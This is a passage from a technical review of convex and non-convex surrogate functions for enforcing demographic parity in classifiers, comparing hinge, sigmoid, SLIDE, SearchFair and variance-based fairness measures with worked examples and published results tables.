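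The two-direction limit applies here as well. The improved bounds add up to B₀ + B₁ − 2(1 − R), which is at least 2R, so one of them is always R or more. No model can therefore satisfy both requirements unless τ is at least R. Every classifier already has a gap of at most R, so the constraint-free criterion then makes the requirements unnecessary. Linear models are less flexible and may not satisfy both even then. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) found a dataset on which no linear model satisfied both with τ as high as 1.13.

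### What their experiments found

Wu and colleagues used sex as the sensitive attribute in two datasets, Adult and a Dutch dataset of 60,420 people in which the task is to predict whether someone has a high-income occupation. They also made a version of Adult with yes-or-no features and shuffled the sexes among the records, which removes any real connection between sex and the other features. The table gives R and the gaps of four models trained without constraints and tested on held-out data.

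| | Adult | Dutch | Adult, sexes shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible gap, R | 0.967 | 0.516 | 0.046 |
| Linear regression | 0.371 | 0.185 | 0.000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.434 | 0.156 | 0.001 |
| Decision tree | 0.316 | 0.184 | 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.447 | 0.144 | 0.001 |

All the gaps are smaller than R, as the criterion requires, but this is a weak test. On Adult, nearly any gap would be smaller than R, and with the sexes shuffled, an ordinary model is unlikely to treat men and women differently.

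Wu and colleagues then trained models on Adult and the Dutch data with hinge constraints and compared them with two methods by Zafar and colleagues, the covariance constraint and a later version with a non-linear function. The hinge constraints achieved much smaller selection-rate gaps than either method, and a lower loss than the later method at the same gap. Wu and colleagues suggest that the straight line used by the covariance constraint is a poor approximation, and that the later method, which is not convex, stops at solutions that are only locally best.

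The theorem cannot explain the small gaps. On Adult, where R is 0.967, the improved bounds are only 0.033 tighter than the plain ones, and no model could have had a two-sided guarantee below 0.967. Wu and colleagues obtained different gaps by varying c₁ and c₂, much as engineers already did with the covariance limit. The experiments are evidence that hinge constraints can work well after tuning, but the engineer still has to measure the gap in decisions.

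### Consistent for accuracy, but not for fairness

The hinge works well for accuracy but guarantees little for fairness. Classification aims to minimise error, and the hinge loss is lowest at a model that makes the right decisions. The loss overstates the error of other models, but this doesn't matter because training moves away from them.

The hinge sum is consistent in the same sense, but for the wrong goal. The theorem implies that as B₁ approaches its minimum, q₁ − q₀ approaches −R, the largest possible gap in favour of group 0. A fair model has a signed gap of zero, halfway between the extremes. At that point the exact value of the gap matters, and the hinge sum may be far from it.

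Many unfair models reach the hinge gap's minimum of zero. Example A with every score halved is one, and adding more applicants with the same scores would not change that. In *SLIDE*, Kim and colleagues call a method fairness-consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that the trained model exceeds the permitted gap by any fixed margin goes to zero. Limiting the hinge gap does not ensure this, because it admits different models from a limit on the selection-rate gap, however much data there is.

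They examined this mismatch on an artificial dataset with two features. For a grid of 200 × 200 linear models, they determined which satisfied a true fairness limit and which satisfied a hinge limit, choosing the hinge limit to make the two sets as similar as possible. The main example used individual fairness, which compares similar people instead of groups. The two sets differed more when the true limit was looser. The same pattern appeared for selection rates.

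The hinge gap did better on real data than one might expect given its lack of guarantees. Kim and colleagues trained small neural networks with different fairness penalties at similar levels of accuracy and measured the selection-rate gap on test data, averaged over three random splits.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Hinge gap | Mean gap | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
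| Bank Marketing, age | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Law school, race | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

The hinge penalty had the smallest gap each time, but its lead over the mean gap on the last two datasets was only 0.001, less than the variation between splits. The covariance is the mean gap multiplied by a constant, so the last two columns should be nearly the same if training and tuning are equivalent. On Bank Marketing they differ by 0.013, which suggests that training details mattered more than the choice between a hinge and a straight line. Kim and colleagues also trained each hinge model from several random starting points and kept the fairest one with suitable accuracy, so the small gaps are partly due to that selection.

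## Which replacement functions reduce the gap in actual decisions?

A classifier can fully satisfy a relaxed fairness constraint and still be unfair. Lohaus and colleagues showed this in 2020 on an artificial dataset with two features, where a straight line separates approvals from rejections. For many combinations of slope and intercept, they plotted the true selection-rate gap next to the values of several relaxations, including the linear one (the mean gap up to a constant factor) and Wu and colleagues' hinge bounds. None of the relaxations matched the true gap well. The linear relaxation did not depend on the intercept, because a constant added to every score cancels when one group's mean is subtracted from the other's. Shifting a line that satisfied the constraint therefore changed the selection-rate gap but not the value of the constraint.

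Flexible models made the problem worse. Lohaus and colleagues trained kernel classifiers, which can draw curved boundaries, on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset. They varied the fairness limit and the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps models simple. With weak regularisation, tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the gap in test decisions. They argue that a flexible model can greatly change the scores of a few people, which moves the group averages but hardly affects the approval rates.

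Donini and colleagues had earlier proved that a small linear relaxation implies a small true gap if the trained model meets a further condition. That condition is not convex, so they checked it only after training. Lohaus and colleagues point out that, by then, one can compute the gap directly from the decisions.

### Searching over the strength of the penalty

Lohaus and colleagues' own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate to steer training but judges fairness by the decisions. It minimises

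training loss + λR + β × (squared size of the weights),

where R is a convex surrogate for the signed gap, such as a hinge sum. Suppose the model favours group 0 when λ is 0. As λ rises, training pushes R down until the model favours group 1. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so it must be zero somewhere in between. The main conditions are that the training problem is strongly convex, which the last term ensures, and that almost nobody scores exactly 0.

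The search starts with the range from 0 to 1 for λ and trains a model at 0.5. It then keeps the half of the range whose ends have gaps of opposite sign, and repeats. Ten steps narrow the range to less than a thousandth. In a finite sample the gap changes in small jumps, so the search may bring it only close to zero, and sampling error still affects the gap among new people.

Experiments compared SearchFair with two linear relaxations, a non-convex method by Cotter and colleagues, an unconstrained model, and a constant classifier that gives everyone the same answer. The tests covered six datasets, with ten repetitions each and a target gap of zero for every fairness method. SearchFair always came very close to zero, and only Cotter and colleagues' method matched it. On Adult and the Dutch data, the linear relaxations worked reasonably well with linear models but failed with flexible ones.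 Every method that achieved a near-zero gap on Adult lost considerable accuracy because it produced something close to the constant classifier.

The comparison partly reflects how Lohaus and colleagues tuned the models. They chose the regularisation strength that gave the highest accuracy. When they also considered fairness in that choice, the linear relaxations improved, but it was unclear whether the constraint or the tuning caused the improvement.

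SearchFair also needs a value of λ that reverses the sign of the gap. Bendekgey and Sudderth showed that no such value exists for some surrogates. For neural networks, whose training loss is not convex, the gap may also jump as λ changes, so a binary search can miss zero.

### How close are the functions to the decision?

Suppose each group has 100 applicants. In group 0, 60 people score 1 and 40 score −1. In group 1, 40 people score 1, 59 score −1, and one person scores 39. The bank approves 60 people from group 0 and 41 from group 1, so the selection-rate gap is 0.19. The table gives the signed difference, group 0 minus group 1, under each function.

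| Function | Formula | Convex? | Range | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 1 if w > 0, otherwise 0 | No | 0 or 1 | 0.19 |
| Linear | w | Yes | No limits | 0 |
| Hinge | max(w + 1, 0) | Yes | 0 upwards | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + eʷ) | Yes | 0 upwards | −0.19 |
| Sigmoid | σ(w) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ) | No | 0 to 1 | 0.09 |
| Tanh | 2σ(2w) − 1 | No | −1 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Scaled sigmoid | σ(10w) | No | 0 to 1 | 0.19 |
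| SLIDE, width 0.1 | 0 up to w = 0, then 10w, then 1 from w = 0.1 | No | 0 to 1 | 0.19 |

One person's score is enough to make the measured gap zero under the linear and hinge functions and to reverse its sign under the log-sigmoid. The bounded functions all give a gap in favor of group 0. Tanh is a sigmoid with twice the steepness, stretched to run from −1 to 1, so its gap has to be halved for comparison with the others, which gives 0.14.

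The bounded functions differ mainly in how close to the threshold they still approximate the indicator. The ordinary sigmoid differs from the indicator by more than 0.1 for scores within about 2.2 of the threshold. σ(10w) differs by that much only within 0.22 of the threshold, and SLIDE with a width of 0.1 does so only for scores from 0 to 0.09. No continuous function can be close to the indicator on both sides of the threshold, because the indicator jumps there.

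### People far from the threshold

Yao and colleagues define the surrogate-fairness gap as the difference between the true signed gap and its surrogate. In the example, it is 0.19 for the linear and hinge functions and about 0.10 for the sigmoid. A fairness penalty reduces the surrogate, but nothing in training reduces this difference.

Under an unbounded function, people far from the boundary, whom Yao and colleagues call large margin points, can dominate the remainder. In their logistic regression models, these points made up more than 5% of the test data on Adult and COMPAS and less than 1% on Bank Marketing. Almost all had positive predictions. These few high scores also make the surrogate vary more from sample to sample.

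Bendekgey and Sudderth tested how a single point affects models trained with different penalties. On artificial data, a logistic regression trained with a linear penalty had an accuracy of 0.74 and a selection-rate gap of 0.03. They added one person to the disadvantaged group with both features equal to 1,000, whom the unconstrained model already classified correctly. At the same gap of 0.03, the linear-penalty model's accuracy fell to 0.53. A model trained with the log-sigmoid sum, which is built like the hinge sum, kept its accuracy of 0.74. The log-sigmoid is also unbounded, but the sum applies it to −w in the disadvantaged group, so a very high score there contributes almost nothing.

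They also worked out when a linear penalty makes training break down. Take a feature that is never negative and has a higher average in group 0, and suppose training lowers its weight by 1. The penalty falls by λ(m₀ − m₁), where m₀ and m₁ are the feature's averages in the two groups. The loss rises by at most v, the feature's average over everyone when people with negative outcomes count as 0. If

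λ > v/(m₀ − m₁),

lowering the weight further always reduces the total, and the training problem has no minimum. For example, suppose the groups are equally large, 3% of men and 1% of women have a certain job, and half of these workers earn a high income. Then v is 0.01 and the critical λ is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5.

On Adult, a feature for protective-service jobs gave a critical λ of about 0.066. Above that value, the predicted probabilities became extremely poor, but accuracy barely changed because only 4% of the people had such jobs. Neural networks can learn features that lower the critical value. On CelebA, where the task was to detect smiling, the linear penalty broke down almost immediately, and its average log-likelihood was 1,000 times worse than that of the alternatives. The problem was milder for networks that started from pre-trained weights.

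One of Bendekgey and Sudderth's alternatives applies a log-sigmoid that depends on the recorded outcome, which turns the penalty into weights on the training examples. Suppose the groups are equally large, group 0 is favoured, and λ is 0.1. Negative examples in group 0 and positive examples in group 1 then have a weight of 1.2, and all others have a weight of 0.8. Training a logistic regression is still a convex problem as long as no weight is negative. Unlike a fixed reweighting, the method involves trying several values of λ and checking the decisions each time. It performed very well in their experiments, but its guarantees are weaker than those of the log-sigmoid sum and the sigmoid. The log-sigmoid sum gave poorer probabilities, and the sigmoid was slightly less accurate on images and text.

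### Results on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS

In 2023, Yao and colleagues compared five functions as penalties for linear classifiers. They used 70% of each dataset for training, 5% for validation and 25% for testing. They chose α for the scaled sigmoid σ(αw) from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on the validation data. The table shows the selection-rate gap on the test data, with accuracy in brackets.

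| Function | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.182 (83.8%) | 0.192 (91.0%) | 0.281 (66.6%) |
| Linear | 0.060 (81.0%) | 0.037 (89.2%) | 0.039 (63.6%) |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 (80.8%) | 0.043 (89.4%) | 0.039 (62.9%) |
| Hinge | 0.051 (80.8%) | 0.035 (89.1%) | 0.033 (62.5%) |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 (80.2%) | 0.021 (88.9%) | 0.034 (62.9%) |
| Scaled sigmoid | 0.029 (80.5%) | 0.014 (88.9%) | 0.030 (62.7%) |

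Every penalty removed most of the original gap. On Adult, the two bounded functions left roughly half the gap that the linear penalty did. The evidence from the other datasets is weaker. On Bank Marketing, the standard deviations of the penalised gaps were between 0.031 and 0.044, larger than any difference between the functions. On COMPAS, the best and worst functions differed by 0.009, with standard deviations of about 0.02. The scaled sigmoid also had an advantage in tuning, because the ordinary sigmoid was one of its five candidates.

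Another remedy from the same paper keeps the function but multiplies it by a factor for one of the groups. After each round of training, the algorithm picks the factor that makes the surrogate equal to the actual gap on the training data, then trains again. On Adult, this reduced the gap from 0.060 to 0.053 with the linear function and from 0.051 to 0.042 with the hinge. With the scaled sigmoid, which had little error to correct, the gap rose from 0.029 to 0.037.

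### What a small surrogate gap guarantees

Suppose φ takes values between 0 and 1 and is within γ of the indicator at every score in the data. Each approved person then contributes at least 1 − γ to the group's average, and each rejected person at most γ. If the approval rates are q₀ and q₁, the averages m₀ and m₁ of φ satisfy

m₀ ≥ (1 − γ)q₀ and m₁ ≤ q₁ + γ(1 − q₁).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

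m₀ − m₁ ≥ (1 − γ)(q₀ − q₁) − γ.

The same holds with the groups swapped. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, therefore,

|q₀ − q₁| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, the true gap is at most about 0.03. The bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose φ is 0.9 for half of group 0 and 0 for the other half, and 0.1 for everyone in group 1. Then γ is 0.1, and the group averages are 0.45 and 0.1, so ε is 0.35. The formula gives 0.5, which equals the gap in decisions.

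Yao and colleagues give a smaller bound for the scaled sigmoid, ½ε + γ, which cannot be right for that function. As γ approaches 0, the surrogate gap approaches the true gap, so the bound would require the true gap to be at most half of itself. Their proof assumes a function that passes through the origin, but the sigmoid equals ½ at 0. The bound does hold for tanh, because its range is twice as wide. Khatti and colleagues adapt the theorem to functions between 0 and 1 and give a bound of ε + γ, which is still slightly too small, since it gives 0.45 in the example above.

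The assumption about γ is strict. With σ(10w), a γ of 0.01 requires that nobody score within 0.46 of the threshold. A second theorem by Yao and colleagues allows exceptions. In the corrected version for a sigmoid, if shares r₀ and r₁ of the two groups score closer to the threshold than this, the bound grows by at most (r₀ + r₁)/2. With 5% of each group that close, the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.08.

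Bendekgey and Sudderth's guarantee for the sigmoid needs no such assumption, but it is much weaker. Because 2σ(w) is never below the indicator, the argument for the hinge sum gives

q₀ − q₁ ≤ 1 + 2(m₀ − m₁).

The average of σ must be at least 0.475 higher in group 1 than in group 0 to certify that group 0's approval rate is at most 5 percentage points higher than group 1's.

### SLIDE

Kim and colleagues designed SLIDE in 2022 so that its error would disappear as the amount of data grows. For a width b, the function is

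- 0 if w ≤ 0,
- w/b if 0 < w ≤ b,
- 1 if w > b.

The SLIDE function has slope 1/b between 0 and b and zero elsewhere. By the threshold identity, the SLIDE gap is the absolute value of the average signed difference in approval rates over thresholds from 0 to b. Only people who score in that range cause error, so the true gap is at most the SLIDE gap plus the larger of the two groups' shares in that range.

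This is why SLIDE, unlike the hinge, can keep the gap in decisions within the limit as the data grow, a property called fairness consistency. Kim and colleagues let b shrink as the number of people, n, rises. Making b smaller than about √(log n / n), which is 0.03 for 10,000 people, does not speed up convergence and makes training harder.

The result fails if scores cluster just above the threshold. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.001 and everyone in group 1 scores −1, the true gap is 1, but with a width of 0.1 the SLIDE gap is 0.01. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest estimating the error after training and rejecting the model if it exceeds 10% of the measured gap. None of their models failed this test.

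In the toy comparison described earlier, the linear models that SLIDE allowed stayed close to those that satisfied the true limit, even at the looser limits that caused problems for the hinge. This held for widths of both 0.01 and 0.1. The table adds SLIDE to the neural-network results from the previous section. The last column gives results for SLIDE when training started from a model trained with the hinge.

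| Data | Hinge | SLIDE | SLIDE, started from hinge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.013 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.015 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| Law school | 0.013 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

The hinge and SLIDE differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. SLIDE had the smallest gap each time, although on Bank Marketing its lead was no larger than the variation between the three random splits. For selection rates, starting SLIDE from the hinge model lost half of the improvement on Adult and all of it on the other two datasets, which suggests that training got stuck near where it began. Kim and colleagues, however, conclude that SLIDE is not sensitive to the starting point.

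### Keeping the decision itself

Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, avoid choosing a surrogate. They give each person i a variable zᵢ that must be 0 or 1 and link it to the score wᵢ through two constraints:

wᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ and wᵢ ≥ −M(1 − zᵢ),

where M is a large number. A positive score forces zᵢ to be 1, and a negative score forces it to be 0. Averaging zᵢ within each group gives the exact approval rates. The difficulty is computational. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

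Solvers usually begin by letting zᵢ be any number between 0 and 1. With a large M, setting every zᵢ to ½ satisfies all the constraints. The two groups then appear to have equal approval rates, and the fairness constraint does not restrict the model. Deza and colleagues show that the linear and hinge surrogates closely resemble this weak relaxation, except that engineers tune M instead of making it large enough to be valid.

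The stronger relaxation penalizes fractional values of zᵢ. Suppose the decision threshold is 0.5, a person's true value is 0.8 and the model predicts 0.8, so the squared error is 0. If zᵢ is ½, the relaxation treats the person as half rejected, with a score of at most 0.5, and half approved, with a score of at least 0.5. The two scores must average 0.8. Scores of 0.5 and 1.1 give the smallest average squared error, which is 0.09. The relaxation is still convex, but fractional values can now hide a gap only by increasing the loss.

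Deza and colleagues tested both formulations on artificial data with 10 features and 15 to 100 people, penalising unfairness at 41 thresholds. The solver had one hour for each problem. The percentages measure how far the best solution found was from a proven lower limit on the objective.

| | Weak formulation | Strong formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the start | 76.9% | 16.9% |
| Distance at the end | 36.6% | 4.9% |
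| Average time | 2,588 seconds | 1,310 seconds |

Exact solutions remain impractical for more than about 100 people. The strong relaxation alone handles 2,000 people in about five seconds, but on the 100-person problems it was difficult to bring the measured unfairness below 0.07 with this method. That measure compares the protected group, which is a quarter of the data, with the whole population, so 0.07 corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 between the groups. Starting from the relaxed solution and adjusting one weight at a time reduced the average distance from the lower limit from 29.8% to 15.1% within about two seconds.

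Even with an exact measure, a model that is fair in training may be unfair to new people. When Deza and colleagues limited the gap at one threshold, many scores ended up close to 0. For example, a model might equalise approval rates by giving ten people in group 1 scores of 0.01. It could then reject similar new applicants because of tiny differences in their features. The linear and hinge surrogates partly avoid this because they also depend on how far people are from the threshold. Deza and colleagues therefore limit the gap at several evenly spaced thresholds around 0, even if the bank will use only one. With this change, the strong relaxation did better on new data than the linear and hinge surrogates.

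### Hard limits on a smooth function

In 2025, Khatti and colleagues combined a steep, bounded surrogate with a hard constraint. The engineer sets the largest acceptable gap, and the optimiser searches for the most accurate model that meets it. A penalty would instead require training models at many strengths to find one within that limit. Several constraints can apply at once, such as a limit on the gap and a four-fifths rule in each direction.

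Their surrogate starts from a ramp that is 0 below −0.5, rises in a straight line to 1 at 0.5, and stays there. To remove the corners, they replace each max(t, 0) in its formula with

½(t + √(t² + μ)),

where a smaller μ gives sharper corners. Unlike SLIDE, whose ramp begins at the threshold, this one is centred on it. Multiplying the score by 10 narrows the ramp to scores between −0.05 and 0.05. Khatti and colleagues report that it often did better than the sigmoid, that steeper versions gave better results, and that strengthening a penalty to reduce the gap further could cost much more accuracy than a hard constraint. The constraint applies to the surrogate on the training data, so an engineer still has to measure the gap in decisions on new data.

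### The price of giving up convexity

Because SLIDE and the sigmoid are not convex, training with them may stop at a poor solution, which is why Kim and colleagues used several random starts. Steep functions also have very small gradients away from the threshold. For a person with a score of 1, the slope of the ordinary sigmoid is about 0.2, while the slope of σ(10w) is about 0.0005. SLIDE's slope is exactly zero outside its narrow range, so the penalty acts directly only on people just above the threshold.

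A neural network's loss is already non-convex, so adding a convex penalty does not restore the guarantee. Insisting on convexity can mean using a less capable model. Bendekgey and Sudderth compared networks trained with their penalties to kernel classifiers trained with SearchFair, using photographs from Faces of the World to detect smiling. The SearchFair classifiers had a gap of zero on the training photographs, but they had a nonzero gap on new photographs and were much less accurate than the networks.

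## What does comparing the spread of scores add?

Suppose two groups of applicants have the same average score, but scores vary more in one of them. A bank that approves only the very best applicants will approve more people from the more varied group, and a bank that rejects only the very worst will also reject more people from it. The mean gap is zero in both cases, but the variance gap, which is the absolute difference between the variances of the two groups' scores, is positive.

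### From average squares to variances

A group's variance is its average squared score minus the square of its mean. If a₀ and a₁ are the average squared scores and μ₀ and μ₁ are the means, the signed difference in variances is

V₀ − V₁ = (a₀ − a₁) − (μ₀ − μ₁)(μ₀ + μ₁).

When the means are equal, the last term vanishes and the variance gap equals the φ-fairness level for φ(w) = w². Otherwise,

variance gap ≤ (gap in average squares) + |μ₀ + μ₁| × (mean gap).

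For the bank in the introduction, the difference in average squares is 0.075 and the last term is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the signed difference in variances is 0.075 − 0.09 = −0.015.

This inequality extends a result by Kim and colleagues. Their method recodes people's data to hide group membership, and they prove limits on the gaps in w and w² for models trained on the recoded data. Together, these limits also cap the variance gap. In their experiments, the trade-off between accuracy and the variance gap looked much like the one for selection rates.

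The variance gap is more sensitive to scale than the mean gap, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies the mean gap by ten and the variance gap by a hundred. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so a gap of 0.015 is larger than it looks. The ratio of the groups' standard deviations doesn't depend on the scale.

### What the variance gap catches and misses

Suppose scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 in both groups, and the standard deviation is 1 in group 0 and 1.2 in group 1. The variance gap is 0.44.

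| Threshold | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | 95.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 20.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% |

An auditor who checked only the threshold of 0 would find equal approval rates. At a threshold of 2, people in group 1 are twice as likely to be approved, and at 3 they are more than four times as likely. The difference in rates never exceeds 4.4 percentage points, so the disparity matters most when a lender or employer is very selective.

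Detecting a difference in variances takes a fair amount of data. With 100 people per group, the estimated difference has a standard error of about 0.25, so a true gap of 0.44 could easily be mistaken for chance. With 1,000 per group, the standard error is about 0.08. Extreme scores also have a large effect on the variance gap. In the previous section's example with 100 applicants per group, one person with a score of 39 made the mean gap zero. That person also accounts for nearly all of the variance gap, which is about 15.

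The variance gap is useful only alongside the mean gap, because on its own it can miss large differences in average scores. Adding 5 to every score in one group leaves both groups' variances unchanged. For yes-or-no decisions, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the approval rate, so approval rates of 0.2 and 0.8 both give a variance of 0.16.

Even together, the two measures can miss a large disparity, as in example A, where both were zero but the approval rates were 75% and 25%. When both are zero, though, the disparity is limited at thresholds far from the mean. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of any group scores more than k standard deviations above its mean. If two groups have the same mean and variance, their approval rates at that threshold can differ by at most 1/(1 + k²). This limit is 1 at the mean, which is no restriction, 0.5 at one standard deviation above it, 0.2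 at two and 0.1 at three.

For normal scores, matching the mean and variance is enough. The approval rate at threshold t is

1 − Φ((t − μ)/σ),

where σ is the group's standard deviation. This depends on the group only through μ and σ, so groups that share both have the same approval rate at every threshold. The same argument works for any other shape of distribution, provided that both groups have it.

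When two groups have normal scores with nearly equal means and standard deviations, their approval rates are also nearly equal. As shown earlier, a difference of δ in means changes an approval rate by at most 0.4δ/σ, where σ is the smaller of the two standard deviations. A difference of η in standard deviations changes it by at most 0.25η/σ. In the table's example, the limit for standard deviations is 0.05, close to the actual maximum of 0.044.

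### A support vector machine with a limit on spread

Olfat and Aswani built this idea into training because they found the mean constraint too weak. For a linear score with weights w, the variance in a group is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of that group's features. They kept the limit on the mean gap and added

−s ≤ wᵀ(Σ₀ − Σ₁)w ≤ s,

where s is the largest variance gap allowed. The constraint does not require the groups' covariance matrices to be similar. It only limits the difference in variance along the one direction that the model uses.

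A constraint on the difference in score variances between groups is usually not convex. Suppose a linear score gives weights w₁ and w₂ to two uncorrelated features, whose variances are 2 and 1 in group 0, and 1 and 2 in group 1. The signed difference in score variances is then w₁² − w₂². The weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) both make it zero, but their average, (1, 0), makes it 1.

Olfat and Aswani's algorithm separates the directions in which group 0 varies more from those in which group 1 does. This turns the difference in variance into one convex function minus another, such as w₁² minus w₂² in the example. The algorithm starts from the model with only the mean constraint. It replaces the subtracted function with its tangent at the current weights, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats from the new weights. A tangent to a convex curve never lies above the curve, so each step never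 understates the variance gap. The process converges to a local optimum. The algorithm penalises the variance gap instead of setting a hard limit, so that every step has a solution.

The first test used 200 artificial data points whose features had different covariances in the two groups. With only the mean constraint, the groups' score distributions were still visibly different. Adding the variance penalty made them almost identical.

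The real datasets covered 6,497 wines, grouped into red and white, and 1,000 German loan applicants, grouped by whether they rented or owned their home. Olfat and Aswani measured unfairness as the largest selection-rate gap at any threshold. A small variance penalty often improved both fairness and accuracy compared with the mean constraint alone, while a large one usually made the model fairer but less accurate. The results are encouraging, but neither dataset was grouped by a characteristic such as sex or race.

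### The variance between group means

Several other fairness measures have "variance" in their name or definition but concern the groups' averages. They come from a standard decomposition. If π₀ and π₁ are the groups' shares of the population and μ is the overall mean, the variance of all scores is

π₀V₀ + π₁V₁ + π₀(μ₀ − μ)² + π₁(μ₁ − μ)².

The first two terms are the average variance within groups, and the last two are the variance between them. Since μ = π₀μ₀ + π₁μ₁, group 0's mean is π₁(μ₀ − μ₁) away from μ, and group 1's is π₀(μ₀ − μ₁) away in the other direction. The between-group part is therefore

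π₀π₁²(μ₀ − μ₁)² + π₁π₀²(μ₀ − μ₁)² = π₀π₁(μ₀ − μ₁)².

In the bank's data, the average variance within groups is 0.0575 and the variance between them is 0.0025, which add up to 0.06. For two groups, penalising the between-group variance is the same as penalising the squared mean gap, but the variance penalty also works for any number of groups.

Shi and colleagues used a similar penalty, the sum over groups of π_g²(μ_g − μ)². Squaring the shares gives small groups even less influence. A group that makes up a tenth of the population contributes a hundredth of its squared distance from the overall mean, instead of a tenth. For two groups the sum is 2π₀²π₁²(μ₀ − μ₁)².

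The main question was how uncertain a model's coefficients are when it is trained on records that arrive one at a time. The penalty depends on the groups' average features, which the algorithm has to estimate from the same records. Each record remains part of every later estimate, so its random error affects many updates. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this and become too narrow when the penalty is strong. In simulations of logistic regression with ten features, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.9% and 96.1% of the time.

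On the Adult dataset, their strongest penalty cut the selection-rate gap by 41% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. They also predicted the logarithm of hourly wages for White US workers in six periods between 1980 and 2015.

| Penalty strength λ | Reduction in gender gap | Increase in squared error | Reduction in age gap | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66.1% | 2.75% | 47.5% | 2.85% |
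| 20 | 90.7% | 5.18% | 81.7% | 8.28% |

These gaps are between average predictions. At λ = 4, the gender gap fell by about two thirds in every period, but the increase in squared error shrank from 8.4% in 1980 to 1.25% in 2011–2015. The wage model used gender as an input, and the coefficient for being female changed sign as λ rose from 1 to 4. Adding a constant to all women's predictions changes their average but not their spread, so a model can reduce the between-group variance to zero without changing the variance gap.

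### Capping the share of variance that S explains

Komiyama and colleagues divided the between-group variance by the total variance. In the bank's data, S explains 0.0025/0.06, or about 4.2%, of the variance in scores. As *Achieving fairness with a simple ridge penalty* explains, their method regresses each feature on S and keeps only the residuals, which are uncorrelated with S. It then predicts the outcome from S and the residuals, capping the share of the predictions' variance that comes from S.

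The bias that this later study found in the original experiments arose in the first of these steps, where Komiyama and colleagues used ridge regression. Ridge regression leaves some correlation between S and the residuals, so the measured share could be too high or too low.

For two groups, a cap of r on the share of score variance explained by S limits the gap between mean scores to √(r/(π₀π₁)) standard deviations of the overall scores. With r = 0.01, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations when the groups are equally large and 0.33 when one group is a tenth of the population. Because the cap is on a ratio, spreading scores out more within groups can also satisfy it. If the bank doubled everyone's distance from their group's average, the share explained by S would fall from 4.2% to 1.1%, but the mean gap would stay the same.

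A cap of zero does not guarantee full independence of S, although *Achieving fairness with a simple ridge penalty* equates the two. In example B, the scores were −1 and 1 in one group and −3 and 3 in the other. If these scores were the values of a feature, regressing that feature on S would leave it unchanged, because both groups average zero. A model could therefore use the feature freely under a cap of zero, and at a threshold of 2 the model would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

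*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) still uses the same kind of cap, with a sensitive attribute that the method has to estimate.

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) extended the between-group variance to attributes with many continuous dimensions, such as a community's demographic profile. A second neural network estimates the average score for each profile by learning to predict the model's output from the profile. The penalty is the variance of these averages. Training lowers scores for profiles whose average is above the overall mean and raises them for profiles below it, in proportion to the distance from that mean.

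In an artificial test, one feature's average varied by profile, while a second feature had the same average for every profile but a spread that varied. The penalty should discourage use of the first feature but not the second. One of the two training procedures matched the best possible trade-off over almost the whole range. The best model under this penalty makes full use of the second feature, so its predictions vary about three times as much for some common profiles as for others.

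Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, define a group's loss as the average prediction error among its members. They are concerned that fairness penalties can produce a model whose loss for one group could still be reduced without raising another's. The variance of group losses, unlike the variance of scores, measures how unequal the groups' errors are, and calculating it requires the recorded outcomes. The table compares the measures on the bank's eight applicants, using the repayments listed earlier and squared error as the loss.

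| Measure | What it compares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Variance gap | Spread of scores within each group | 0.015 |
| Between-group variance | Average scores | 0.0025 |
| Shi and colleagues' sum | Average scores, with squared group shares | 0.00125 |
| Share explained by S | Between-group variance divided by the total | 4.2% |
| Variance of group losses | Average errors | 0.0014 |

The average squared error is 0.15 in group 0 and 0.075 in group 1, so the predictions are worse for group 0, which has the higher scores.

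### Selection when one group's scores are noisier

Unequal spread can come from the measurement rather than the people. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), Vitalii Emelianov and colleagues studied an employer who sees only an estimate of each candidate's quality. True quality has the same normal distribution in both groups, and the estimates are unbiased for both but noisier for one.

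Suppose true quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the groups are equally large. The noise in the estimates has a standard deviation of 0.5 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. The estimates then have variances of 1.25 and 2, so an employer who hires everyone with an estimate above 2 will hire more people from group 1, many of whom pass the cutoff only because of noise. Among candidates with an estimate of 2, true quality averages 2/1.25 = 1.6 in group 0 and 2/2 = 1 in group 1.

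The table compares three rules that each select about 5.8% of all candidates.

| Rule | Selected in group 0 / group 1 | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Highest estimates | 3.7% / 7.9% | 1.52 |
| Equal selection rates | 5.8% / 5.8% | 1.60 |
| Highest expected quality, given the noise | 7.9% / 3.7% | 1.63 |

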